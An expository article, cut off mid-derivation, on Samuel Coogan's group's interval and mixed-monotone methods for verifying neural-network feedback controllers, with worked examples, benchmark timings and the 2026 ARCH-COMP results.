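# Samuel Coogan's formal methods for neural-network controllers: what they can and cannot guarantee

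## The method and the statement it proves

Samuel Coogan is a control theorist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who develops tools to verify that robots and other computer-controlled machines are safe, with an emphasis on transportation. He works on neural networks mainly with Akash Harapanahalli of Georgia Tech and Saber Jafarpour, who has since moved to the University of Colorado Boulder.

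Coogan's group works on feedback control, in which a controller repeatedly reads the state of a machine (positions, speeds, angles) and issues a command such as a force or a steering angle. Engineers sometimes train a neural network for this job, for instance to imitate an optimisation routine that needs too much computation to run on board. Training does not guarantee safety. A slight change in the network's input can produce a large change in its output, which then affects the next input. The group's methods aim to prove mathematically that the machine and the network are safe when running together.

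### The problem

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, start from a physical system, the plant, that obeys a known differential equation

ẋ = f(x, u, w).

Here x is the list of n state variables, ẋ their rates of change, u the command, and w a disturbance such as wind or an error in the model. The network, with its weights fixed after training, supplies u = N(x). Putting this into the equation gives the closed loop, ẋ = f(x, N(x), w), in which plant and controller affect each other. The system may start anywhere in a box, meaning one interval for each state variable, and w may vary over time in any way within its own box. The reachable set R(t) contains every state the closed loop can be in at time t, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. Safety requires that R(T) lie inside a target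 region at some final time T and that R(t) stay outside an unsafe region at every moment up to T.

Simulation cannot settle this, because each run tests only one starting state under one disturbance signal. The box contains infinitely many starting states, and each disturbance signal is a whole function of time, so a thousand safe runs don't show that the untested cases are safe. Testing a grid of starting states becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With ten values for each variable, a ten-state quadrotor requires ten billion runs for a single disturbance signal. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, cite this growth with dimension as a reason to certify a quadrotor of that size with bounds instead of samples.

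Computing R(t) exactly is intractable in general, so the group computes an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain R(t) and is usually larger. If this set misses the unsafe region, so does R(t), and the proof is complete. If it touches the unsafe region, the system may be unsafe or the set may be too large. The computation cannot distinguish these cases, so a result of "not proved" is not evidence of danger. Jafarpour and colleagues could not verify several standard benchmarks because the over-approximation's excess size, usually called conservatism, built up over long time horizons. Those failures show that the bounds were too loose, not that the controllers were unsafe. Most of the technical effort goes into reducing conservatism.

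### Inclusion functions and the dependency problem

The basic tool comes from interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Kearfott's *Interval Computations* gives the elementary rules. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. The difference is [a − d, b − c], because the smallest result comes from subtracting the largest second number from the smallest first number.

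An inclusion function extends this to a whole formula, taking a box of inputs and returning a box certain to contain all the outputs. The tightest inclusion function returns the smallest such box, but finding it means solving an optimisation problem that is usually too hard. Software instead breaks the formula into steps whose exact ranges are easy to state (sums, products, powers, sines) and chains their interval versions together. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) automated this in numpy, the standard numerical library for Python, in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*.

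The chaining always gives bounds that contain the true range, but they are often wider than necessary. For x in [0, 1], x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two appearances of x as unrelated. Because of this dependency problem, two ways of writing the same function can give different bounds. Harapanahalli and colleagues show that on [−1, 1], (x + 1)² gives the exact range [0, 4], while the expanded form x² + 2x + 1 gives [−1, 4].

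The way an expression is written can decide whether a proof succeeds. In the 2026 work on certified controllers, Harapanahalli and colleagues needed to show that a quantity is never positive. One arrangement of the terms gave the range [−5.75, 1.5], which includes positive values and so could not prove the claim. An algebraically equal arrangement gave [−5, 0] over the same inputs, which was enough.

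One remedy is to cut the box into pieces, bound the function on each, and take the union. Another is to bound the function's slope, or derivative, on the box. The value at one corner, plus the largest possible rise or fall from there, then bounds the function everywhere on the box. For x − x this bound is exact because the derivative is 1 − 1 = 0, so the two appearances of x cancel before any intervals are used. As the box shrinks, the error of chained rules falls in proportion to its width, while the error of slope-based bounds falls in proportion to the square of its width.

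On a wide box, neither approach is necessarily better. For x(x − 1) on [0, 1], whose true range is [−1/4, 0], Kearfott obtains [−1, 0] by chaining and [−3/4, 1/4] from slopes measured at the midpoint. Both ranges are certain to contain the true range, so their overlap, [−3/4, 0], must contain it too.

### Bounding the network

A network is also a formula, but one with thousands of repeated variables, and plain interval rules applied layer by layer can become very loose. The group uses an existing algorithm, CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. CROWN puts two straight lines around each neuron's response, one above and one below. A common type of neuron, for example, outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. When z lies between −1 and 1, the output lies below the line (z + 1)/2 and above the line 0. CROWN combines these lines through all the layers and arrives at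 linear bounds on the whole network,

C₁x + d₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ C₂x + d₂,

valid for every x in the box. The smaller the box, the closer together the two bounds lie, so the method runs CROWN afresh on the current box at each time step.

These bounds still depend on x, and this dependence matters later. They limit the size of the command and retain information about how it changes with the state, which a single interval for u would lose.

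CROWN remains in wide use for this purpose. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* and similar recent tools differ mainly in what they do with the plant:

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the controller's outputs with CROWN, then propagates the plant's states forward with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) changes the network's architecture so that two ordinary forward passes are enough to bound its outputs, and compares its approach with methods including CROWN.

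### The embedding system

The remaining step is to move the box through time. Let p(t) be its lower corner and q(t) its upper corner, each a list of n numbers. The embedding system is a differential equation for both corners together, with 2n states:

- dpᵢ/dt = a lower bound on fᵢ over the face of the box where xᵢ = pᵢ
- dqᵢ/dt = an upper bound on fᵢ over the face of the box where xᵢ = qᵢ

Both bounds allow for every disturbance in the disturbance box, so each face of the state box moves at the worst rate found anywhere on that face. Only the rates on the faces matter, because a trajectory can leave the state box only by crossing a face. When a trajectory reaches the upper face in direction i, its i-th coordinate is rising no faster than the largest rate on that face. The face is moving at least that fast, so the trajectory cannot cross it.

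The construction comes from the theory of mixed monotone systems, in which the equations of motion split into an increasing and a decreasing part. Coogan and Arcak applied this theory to reachable sets in 2015. Coogan's 2020 tutorial, *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, collected the results and their older origins. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) combined mixed monotonicity with CROWN.

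The central theorem of *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis* concerns the closed loop with its network. Start the embedding system at the corners of the initial box, with valid bounds on the plant and the network. Then

R(t) ⊆ [p(t), q(t)] for every t ≥ 0.

One trajectory of the doubled system encloses every trajectory of the original system, for all allowed starting states and disturbances. The theorem holds regardless of how the network was trained. It does not limit how large the enclosing box may grow, so the enclosure can be correct but too large to be useful.

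The theorem applies to the exact trajectory of the embedding system, which a computer only approximates. The 2023 experiments advanced the box's corners in finite Euler steps, and the toolbox did not yet account for floating-point error. Interval software can handle floating-point error by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as Kearfott explains. Until an implementation accounts for the errors from both Euler steps and floating-point arithmetic, a computed box that clears an obstacle by a tiny margin does not strictly prove that the system avoids it.

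### Three ways to combine the bounds

The theorem leaves open how to combine the bounds on the plant with those on the network. Jafarpour and colleagues compare three ways on a system small enough to work out on paper. It has two states and no disturbance, and a linear rule stands in for the network:

ẋ = Ax + Bu, with A = [−2 1; 1 −2], B = [0; 1] and u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

The plant is ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u. It settles to the origin without control, and the controller makes it settle faster. The task is to find boxes centred on the origin, with half-widths ξ₁ and ξ₂, that are forward invariant. A box is forward invariant if a system that starts in the box never leaves it, which requires that the motion not point outward anywhere on its faces.

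The right-hand face, x₁ = ξ₁, does not involve the controller. There ẋ₁ is at most −2ξ₁ + ξ₂, which is zero or negative when ξ₁/ξ₂ ≥ 1/2. The left-hand face gives the same condition by symmetry. The remaining conditions are on the top face, x₂ = ξ₂, and its mirror image at the bottom.

The crudest analysis lets u take any value that the rule produces anywhere in the box, regardless of the current state. At the point (0, ξ₂), the real command is −3ξ₂, which pushes the state down. But the rule produces +3ξ₂ at the opposite point, (0, −ξ₂), so the analysis must also allow +3ξ₂ at (0, ξ₂). With that input, ẋ₂ = −2ξ₂ + 3ξ₂ = ξ₂, which is positive, so the state leaves the box. This happens for every choice of half-widths, so the analysis certifies no box, although both the plant and the closed loop are stable.

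The interconnection-based bound includes only the commands that the rule produces on the face being checked. On the top face, u lies between −3ξ₁ − 3ξ₂ and 3ξ₁ − 3ξ₂. Adding the largest value of the plant's own part, ξ₁ − 2ξ₂, gives ẋ₂ ≤ 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂. The bound therefore certifies every box with 1/2 ≤ ξ₁/ξ₂ ≤ 5/4.

The interaction-based bound keeps the command as a function of the state and adds it to the plant before taking the worst case. The terms x₁ and −3x₁ combine into −2x₁, so ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 5x₂. On the top face this is at most 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂, and the certified range widens to 1/2 ≤ ξ₁/ξ₂ ≤ 5/2. The range is exact in this example, because outside it the state moves out of the box from at least one corner.

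The interaction-based bound proves that the box with half-widths (2, 1) is invariant, but the interconnection-based bound cannot. On the box's right-hand face, ẋ₁ = −4 + x₂, which lies between −5 and −3. On its top face, ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 5, which lies between −9 and −1. All the motion is inward, so the box is invariant. The interconnection-based bound treats the two parts of ẋ₂ on the top face separately. The plant's part, x₁ − 2, lies between −4 and 0, and the command, −3x₁ − 3, lies between −9 and 3. Adding these ranges gives −13 to 3. To reach 3, x₁ would have to equal 2 in the plant and −2 in the controller at the same moment. This is the same error as in x − x, where two occurrences of one variable are treated as independent.

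The same bounds determine how the box changes over time. If r₁ and r₂ are its current half-widths, the embedding system gives dr₁/dt = −2r₁ + r₂ in all three cases, and dr₂/dt equals the bound for the top face. Solving these equations gives the last column below.

| Treatment of the controller | Bound on ẋ₂ at the top face | Value for the box (2, 1) | Long-run size of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 4ξ₁ + ξ₂ | 9 | grows like e^(2t) |
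| Interconnection-based | 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ | 3 | shrinks like e^(−t) |
| Interaction-based | 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ | −1 | shrinks like e^(−1.44t) |

The true reachable set shrinks like e^(−3t), much faster than the box from even the best of the three methods, although that method's bound on each face is exact. The gap comes from the wrapping effect, the error that builds up from enclosing a set that is not a box in a new box at every moment. Despite its failure on the box (2, 1), the interconnection-based bound still proves that every trajectory from there converges to the origin, because its box first grows taller and then shrinks to the origin.

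With a real network, CROWN's linear bounds replace the rule −3x₁ − 3x₂. For a nonlinear plant, the interaction-based method also needs bounds on the slopes of f, which take extra time to compute. The second part of the theorem proves that, for linear plants, the interaction-based box always lies inside the interconnection-based one. No such ranking holds for nonlinear plants. Jafarpour and colleagues tested both methods on a four-state model of a bicycle, with a network trained to steer around a circular obstacle. The interaction-based boxes were tighter at first, then lost accuracy over longer horizons as the bounds on the slopes loosened. Because both bounds are valid, they could also take the overlap at each step, which gave tighter boxes than either bound alone.

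## Proofs over a fixed time, tested on a vehicle platoon and in a 2026 competition

The faster the embedding system's box grows, the shorter the period a proof can cover. Part of the growth comes from the wrapping effect, which occurs even in a system with no network, no disturbance and exact bounds on every face.

### A rotation that boxes cannot follow

Take the two-state system

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁.

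Every trajectory circles the origin at a constant distance and returns to its starting point at t = 2π. If the starting set is a square centred on the origin with half-width r, the true reachable set at time t is that square rotated by an angle t.

In the embedding system, the right-hand face moves at the largest value of ẋ₁ = x₂ on that face, which is r at the top corner. The other three faces also move outward at rate r. So dr/dt = r, and the half-width r grows like e^t. After one turn, the box is e^(2π) ≈ 535 times too wide.

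Most of this overestimate comes from redrawing the box repeatedly, rather than from its shape. The smallest upright box around a rotated square is at most √2 times as wide as the square. But each new box has corners that no trajectory reached, and the calculation carries those corners forward as if the system could be there. Redrawing the box every eighth of a turn multiplies the half-width by √2 eight times over a full turn, a factor of 16. Redrawing it more often makes the result worse, so a finer time step does not fix the problem. The embedding system, which redraws the box continuously, reaches the limit of 535.

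A better inclusion function would not help either, since the bounds here are already exact. Jafarpour and colleagues note that even the tightest inclusion function can leave an error proportional to the size of the starting box. In the rotation, the excess half-width after one turn is 534.5r, so halving the starting box's width only halves the error.

Cutting the starting box into pieces exploits this proportionality, at a high price. With k parts per axis there are k² small boxes of half-width r/k. Each one's centre returns to where it began, while its half-width grows 535.5-fold. The outermost centres start at r(1 − 1/k) along each axis, so the union of the final boxes has half-width

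r(1 − 1/k) + 535.5r/k = r(1 + 534.5/k).

Accuracy of 10% needs about 5,345 parts per axis, or 29 million boxes, for a system with only two states.

### Reducing the growth

In most systems, the set of reachable states does not grow at the same rate everywhere. In *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) use these differences to choose where and when to divide the box that bounds those states. At the start of each control interval, their algorithm runs the embedding system for a fraction of the interval and extrapolates the box's width to the end. If the predicted width exceeds a limit set by the user, the algorithm returns to the start of the interval and halves the box along every axis.

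They also prove a bound on the error. The error from the starting box grows no faster than e^(ct), where c measures how quickly nearby trajectories of the embedding system can separate. Loose network bounds and disturbances add two more terms, which also grow with e^(ct) when c is positive. When c is negative, the error from the starting box shrinks toward zero. For the rotation, c = 1, so the theorem gives e^t, which matches the growth found above. Adaptive cutting doesn't help there, because boxes widen equally fast everywhere and at all times.

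On the bicycle model, over 1.25 s, the adaptive version took 3.3 s of computing time, while uniform cutting took 4.3 s and gave a final box of nearly the same volume (0.79 against 0.80). When the algorithm cut boxes without rerunning CROWN on all the pieces, the time fell to 1.6 s but the volume roughly doubled. Dimension is the larger obstacle, because halving a box along every axis produces 16 pieces with four states, 4,096 with twelve, and about 10⁶⁰ with 200.

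A cheaper remedy is to track extra variables that are combinations of the existing ones. For the rotation, add x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Let a be the half-width of the box and b the bound on the size of the sum and the difference. On the face x₁ = a, the bound on the sum implies x₂ ≤ b − a, which is tighter than x₂ ≤ a whenever b is less than 2a. The bounds then obey

da/dt = b − a, db/dt = 2a − b,

and in the long run they grow like e^(0.414t) instead of e^t. After one turn the box is about 16 times too wide, not 535. The extra variables cut off the corners of the box, turning it into an octagon, which fits a turned square better. But someone has to choose useful combinations. Jafarpour and colleagues used this same pair on TORA, a benchmark in which a swinging weight steadies a cart on a spring. The proof succeeded but took 5.6 s, against 0.14 s for a rival tool, POLAR.

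The group's newer method lets the shape turn with the system. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, describe a polytope by

y_low ≤ α(x − x̊) ≤ y_high,

where x̊ is one simulated trajectory, the rows of the matrix α give the directions of the faces, and y_low and y_high say how far out the faces lie. The directions change according to

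dα/dt = −αA,

where A is the matrix of slopes of the plant's equations at x̊. In a linear system ẋ = Ax, the quantity α(x − x̊) then stays constant along every trajectory, because the change in α cancels the change in x − x̊. The faces never need to move outward. For the rotation, the square simply turns, and the error is zero.

In a nonlinear system, the cancellation removes the first-order part of the motion. The faces must still move outward to allow for disturbances and the curvature of the equations, but the curvature term shrinks with the square of the polytope's size. Harapanahalli and Coogan tested this on the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system that settles into a repeating cycle. The compiled code took 0.0076 s to follow the set through slightly more than one cycle.

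This accuracy requires storing more numbers. For 200 states, the matrix α has n² = 40,000 entries, while a box needs only 400 numbers. The curvature term also becomes large when the starting set is wide, so cutting may still be necessary. A version with ellipsoids solves an optimisation problem at every time step and took 18.6 s on a four-state robot arm. Neither example contained a neural network, though the group has since used the polytopes with CROWN.

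### The 200-state platoon

Plain boxes still suit large systems because the embedding system only doubles the number of states. Jafarpour and colleagues tested this scaling on a platoon of up to 50 vehicles moving in two dimensions. Each vehicle has four states, two for position and two for velocity. A neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader around a circular obstacle, and each of the other vehicles follows the one ahead using a conventional control rule.

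They ran ReachMM, their Python tool, with both the interconnection-based and the interaction-based bounds. The comparison tools were POLAR and JuliaReach, which represent sets with polynomials and error terms. The run times in seconds were:

| Vehicles | States | Interconnection-based | Interaction-based | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.297 | 0.635 | 9.35 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.399 | 1.37 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
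| 9 | 36 | 0.574 | 3.14 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.999 | 9.74 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.42 | 46.4 | 4,256 | failed |

JuliaReach was the fastest tool for a single vehicle, but with 80 or more states it either timed out or reached its limit on validation steps, whatever settings the group tried. As the number of states rose fiftyfold, runtime rose about eightfold for the interconnection-based method, 73-fold for the interaction-based method and 455-fold for POLAR.

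The rival tools solved an easier version of the problem, without the disturbances and acceleration limit that ReachMM handled. But the comparison covers only run time, not how tight each tool's sets were. Of the group's own two methods, the slower interaction-based one gave tighter boxes for the nine-vehicle platoon.

The conditions were also mild. The proof covers 1.5 s, each starting position lies in a square 0.05 wide, and the starting velocities are known exactly. With a wider starting box or a longer period, the wrapping effect would add more error to the bounds.

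Most importantly, the experiment enlarges the plant but not the network. Only the leader has a network, so CROWN bounds the same small controller whether the platoon has one vehicle or 50. For a network with k layers of M neurons, the computation CROWN needs grows like k²M³. Making every layer ten times wider multiplies that computation by about a thousand, and the method repeats it at every time step. The platoon is good evidence that boxes scale with the number of plant states, but it doesn't show whether the method scales to large networks.

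Jafarpour and colleagues also verified properties on three benchmarks from a 2022 competition. Their method failed on the competition's other benchmarks because of "large time horizons and excessive over-approximation buildup". They only partly verified one of the three, a spacecraft docking problem, because they checked four chosen starting sets instead of the benchmark's full set.

### The 2026 competition

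The group's newer tool, immrax, can run on graphics processors and supports both boxes and moving polytopes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its part in a yearly "friendly competition" in 2026. The participants, including Coogan and Harapanahalli, wrote the report together and did not rank the tools. All four tools ran on the same hardware, so their times are easier to compare than times from separate papers.

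The tools differ mainly in the shapes they use. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of line segments. Rotating a zonotope only turns its segments, which causes no wrapping. Polynomial zonotopes can also represent curved sets. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, uses Taylor models for the plant and CROWN-type bounds for the network, and can split the starting set and check the pieces in parallel. immrax used boxes for cruise control and moving polytopes in its other reported results.

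The competition had 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or starting conditions, each of which counts as an instance. CORA and CROWN-Reach each verified 14 instances, although CORA verified one of them, a pole balanced on a cart, only after the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. JuliaReach verified 11. The immrax team reported results for only six instances, four as verified and two (a pendulum and attitude control) as violated. Sasaki and colleagues don't explain the missing results, which could be failures or benchmarks the team did not attempt.

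The table gives the time in seconds for selected instances. A dash means that the tool reported no result.

| Instance | immrax | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.12 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.49 |
| TORA, tanh controller | 0.040 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 32.6 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Navigation, standard controller | – | 412 | 135 | not proved |
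| Quadrotor, 12 states | – | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
| Docking, full starting set | – | not proved | – | not proved |

immrax was the fastest tool on cruise control and TORA, by a factor of three or more. Its times are for slightly different closed loops, however. It assumes that the network updates its command continuously, while the benchmarks hold each command fixed for a short interval.

The speed advantage disappeared on the navigation task, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after 6 s. immrax had to cut the starting set into 225 pieces and took 32.6 s, about 14 times as long as CORA. CORA's own time depended heavily on how the controller was trained. It took 412 s to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 s for one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust, although both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

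The number of states is a poor guide to how difficult a system is to verify with these methods. The quadrotor has 12 states and the platoon has 200, yet only two tools could prove that the quadrotor reaches the right altitude and stays there within the 5 s horizon. Its equations are strongly nonlinear, and six of its states start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach split this set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only on a set one hundredth as wide in each of the six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume.

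No tool solved the full docking benchmark, which requires a spacecraft to keep its speed below 0.2 + 2nd for 40 s, where d is its distance from the target and n = 0.001027. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear condition. It does leave little margin. At the worst corner of the starting set, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a bound that overstates the speed by 2% fails. But the size of the computed reachable set also matters. CORA's simulated runs looked stable while its reachable set, in the report's words, "explodes over time". JuliaReach could finish the proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

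None of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The competition used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, and the verdicts were essentially the same. The clearest progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

A separate group found a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) applied interval embeddings to systems whose equations of motion are neural networks. On two small examples, their boxes were faster to compute but looser than CORA's zonotopes and the star sets of another tool, NNV.

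### Exact verification

All these tools rely on over-approximation, so they can end without an answer. Exact verifiers avoid this for a network on its own. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, handles neurons that output either zero or their own input. Each such neuron gives two cases, and within each combination of cases the whole network is linear. A solver searches the combinations until it proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Mixed-integer programming, which represents each neuron's case as a variable equal to 0 or 1, works similarly.

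Exact methods may have to search up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations for the platoon leader's 200 hidden neurons. Solvers can discard most of them in large groups, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. CROWN does no such search, so its running time is predictable, but its bounds are looser.

Some tools work between these extremes. CROWN-Reach splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounds each again, and also samples trajectories to look for violations. CORA simulates random runs first and, if one breaks the rule, confirms the violation with a set computation. Such tools can report "violated" as well as "verified", and they report "unknown" only when they find neither a proof nor a violation.

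A closed loop uses the network at every control step, so an exact encoding needs a new copy of it each time. Even with an exact encoding of the network, the tool must still over-approximate the plant's motion between steps. The rotation contains no network, so a perfect network verifier would not reduce its 535-fold error.

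## Proofs for all future time, tested on a segway and a quadrotor

A proof that a system is safe for five seconds doesn't show that it stays safe afterwards. A cart that rolls toward a wall at 1 m/s from 5.5 m away is safe for five seconds and crashes half a second later. In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) note that any simulated trajectory has to stop at some time T, and the state may leave the safe set just afterwards. Choosing a larger T only postpones the problem, and the wrapping effect makes safety harder to prove for each extra second.

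A system that starts in a forward invariant set never leaves it, so if the set contains no unsafe states, the system stays safe for all future time.

### One evaluation instead of a trajectory

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove invariance with the embedding system, but without running it through time. They evaluate its equations once, at the corners p and q of a candidate box. The box is forward invariant if, for every i,

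dpᵢ/dt ≥ 0 and dqᵢ/dt ≤ 0.

These inequalities mean that the motion on every face points inward or along the face, whatever the disturbance. Nagumo's theorem, a classical result on differential equations, then guarantees that no trajectory leaves the box. The check takes no time steps, so it has no Euler error, though it still has floating-point error. A failed check proves that the box is not invariant only if the bounds on the faces are exact.

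If a box passes the test, running the embedding system forward from it produces smaller and smaller boxes, each of which is also forward invariant. These boxes converge to a final box that attracts every trajectory that starts in the original box.

Harapanahalli and colleagues tested this on two vehicles with eight states in total. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and the other follows using a conventional rule. They used boxes slanted to align with the directions in which the system settles. Checking the first box took 0.38 s, and computing a nested family of 93 took 40 s. In the first box, the leader is within 0.06 units of its resting point, while the nearest obstacle is more than 3 units away. The proof therefore covers the vehicles once they have nearly settled, but not their trip around the obstacles.

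### A system with no invariant box

Slanted faces are often unavoidable. Take a mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂, pushed by a force u:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u.

Any box around the origin with half-widths a and b has a corner at (a, b), where the position is at its limit and still increasing at rate b. The controller affects only ẋ₂, so no controller can keep the state in the box. Many mechanical systems have this problem, because a force changes the position only by changing the velocity.

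The remedy is to cut off the corners where the mass is far out and still moving outward. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, take the box with half-widths of 1 and add the constraint |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1. This leaves a hexagon with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). With the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, three faces need checking, and the opposite three follow by symmetry:

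- On the right face, x₁ = 1, the new constraint restricts x₂ to [−1, 0]. So ẋ₁ = x₂ is never positive.
- On the top face, x₂ = 1, x₁ lies in [−1, 0]. So ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 3 lies between −3 and −1.
- On the slanted face, x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at the rate x₂ + u = −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2.

The motion never points outward, so the hexagon is forward invariant.

### The lifted system

To automate this check, Harapanahalli and Coogan give every pair of opposite faces its own coordinate. They write y = Hx, where each row of the matrix H is one face direction. For the hexagon, y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ and y₃ = x₁ + x₂. In these coordinates the hexagon's constraints describe the box [−1, 1]³, so the embedding system applies again. They call the equations for y the lifted system.

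Real states satisfy y₃ = y₁ + y₂, so many points in the box match no real state. The software uses this equation to shrink each face before bounding the motion there. On the face y₁ = 1, for example, y₂ = y₃ − 1 cannot be positive, so y₂ lies in [−1, 0] and y₃ in [0, 1].

The software must also recover x from y, since the plant's equations and the network both take x as input. Several formulas do this. For example, x₁ equals both y₁ and y₃ − y₂. The formulas agree on real states but differ elsewhere in the box, so they can give different bounds. With a standard choice, the pseudoinverse of H, the bounds on the outward speed are 0, −1 and −4/3 for the right, top and slanted faces. The bound for the slanted face is looser than the −2 calculated by hand because the shrunken face still includes impossible points such as y = (0, 0, 1). Using x₁ = y₃ − y₂ and x₂ = y₂ gives the exact values 0, −1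 and −2.

The shrinking step matters more in this example because without it, the pseudoinverse would give a bound of 2/3 on the right face, and the proof would fail.

### From condition to training loss

Let rᵢ be the computed upper bound on the outward speed at face i. The polytope is invariant if no rᵢ is positive. Harapanahalli and Coogan turn this into a penalty,

Σ max(0, rᵢ + ε),

with a small positive ε. The penalty is zero once the motion on every face points inward at a speed of at least ε. They add it to the usual training objective, which might ask the network to imitate an existing controller. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights, along with the formula for recovering x from y, until every rᵢ is zero or negative.

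At that point training stops, and the proof is already complete because each rᵢ covers a whole face of the polytope. A penalty computed only at sampled states could reach zero while the condition failed between the samples. The polytope stays fixed during training, so the engineer has to choose a suitable one in advance.

### The segway

The first test used a segway model with three states: tilt angle, forward speed and tilt rate. Harapanahalli and Coogan trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to imitate a standard linear controller while keeping the state in a fixed polytope. They compared the result with FI-ODE, the method of Huang and colleagues. Both proofs allow for errors of up to 2% in the model's parameters.

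FI-ODE encloses the segway's upright position in an ellipsoid, xᵀPx ≤ 0.15, and learns the matrix P together with the controller. After training, it covers the ellipsoid's surface with sample points and uses CROWN to bound the motion around each one. Huang and colleagues also tested a controller trained without one part of their method. It kept 97.8% of trajectories inside its ellipsoid under adversarial conditions, but they could not certify it against parameter errors. The controller trained with the full method kept all 1,000 trajectories inside and passed certification.

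Polytope training took 150 s, of which 139 s was setup, mainly compiling the code. FI-ODE took 2,758 s, about 18 times as long. But the polytope's volume was 0.00152, about a hundredth of the 0.158 for FI-ODE's ellipsoid. In three dimensions, that corresponds to a set about a fifth as wide in each direction.

Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect the difference arises because FI-ODE can reshape its set during training, while their polytope cannot change. They also acknowledge their simpler condition may be too conservative. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. They chose the polytope's size before training, so the method might be able to certify a larger one.

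### The invariance platoon

The second test used a platoon of vehicles to measure how training time grows with the number of states. Each vehicle has a position and a velocity along a line, and a hexagon like the one above limits both. The same network commands every vehicle, whereas only the leader had a network in the 200-state platoon. The network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and disturbances change each vehicle's acceleration by up to 10%.

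| Vehicles | States | Setup (s) | Training (s) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 35.8 | 6.90 | 724 |
| 10 | 20 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 725 |
| 16 | 32 | 128 | 170 | 807 |
| 22 | 44 | 264 | 408 | 890 |
| 28 | 56 | 478 | 1,040 | 1,267 |

Training took 150 times as long with seven times as many state variables, partly because it needed more steps. The time per step rose 86-fold, somewhat faster than the square of the number of variables. Testing a grid of states would still take far longer, because ten values per variable would require 10⁵⁶ points.

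However, the training objective contained only the invariance penalty. The network only had to keep the vehicles in their hexagons, so the test does not show how much harder training becomes when the controller must also perform a task well.

Training also assumes that the engineer can still change the controller, but a regulator may receive a finished one. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) point out in *Toward AI Trustworthiness* that the group's 2023 method can check a candidate set for such a controller but offers no way to search for another if the check fails. Their own method trains a second network to distort the state space until a cube in the new coordinates passes the check. It found invariant sets for all 45 controllers they tried, on systems with two to six states. For the six-state aircraft, though, the sets had only 0.016% to 0.025% of the volume that domain experts preferred, so small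 certified sets are not unique to polytopes.

### Contraction on a quadrotor

A quadrotor that follows changing flight plans has no single resting point to enclose. In their 2026 work, Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore prove contraction, meaning that nearby trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate. If the planned flight is itself a trajectory of the closed loop, the real flight converges to it. The controller is

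u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′,

where π is the network, x′ the planned state and u′ the planned command. It needs only two evaluations of the network at each moment.

The proof needs a way to measure distance, called a metric, which can vary from state to state. A second network learns it. With one state, the metric is a scale factor Θ. Let J be the slope of the closed-loop equation and c the required contraction rate. A small gap between two trajectories then shrinks at rate c or faster if

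Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)) ≤ 0.

The usual form of the condition multiplies everything out and doubles it:

Θ²J + JΘ² + ΘΘ̇ + Θ̇Θ + 2cΘ² ≤ 0.

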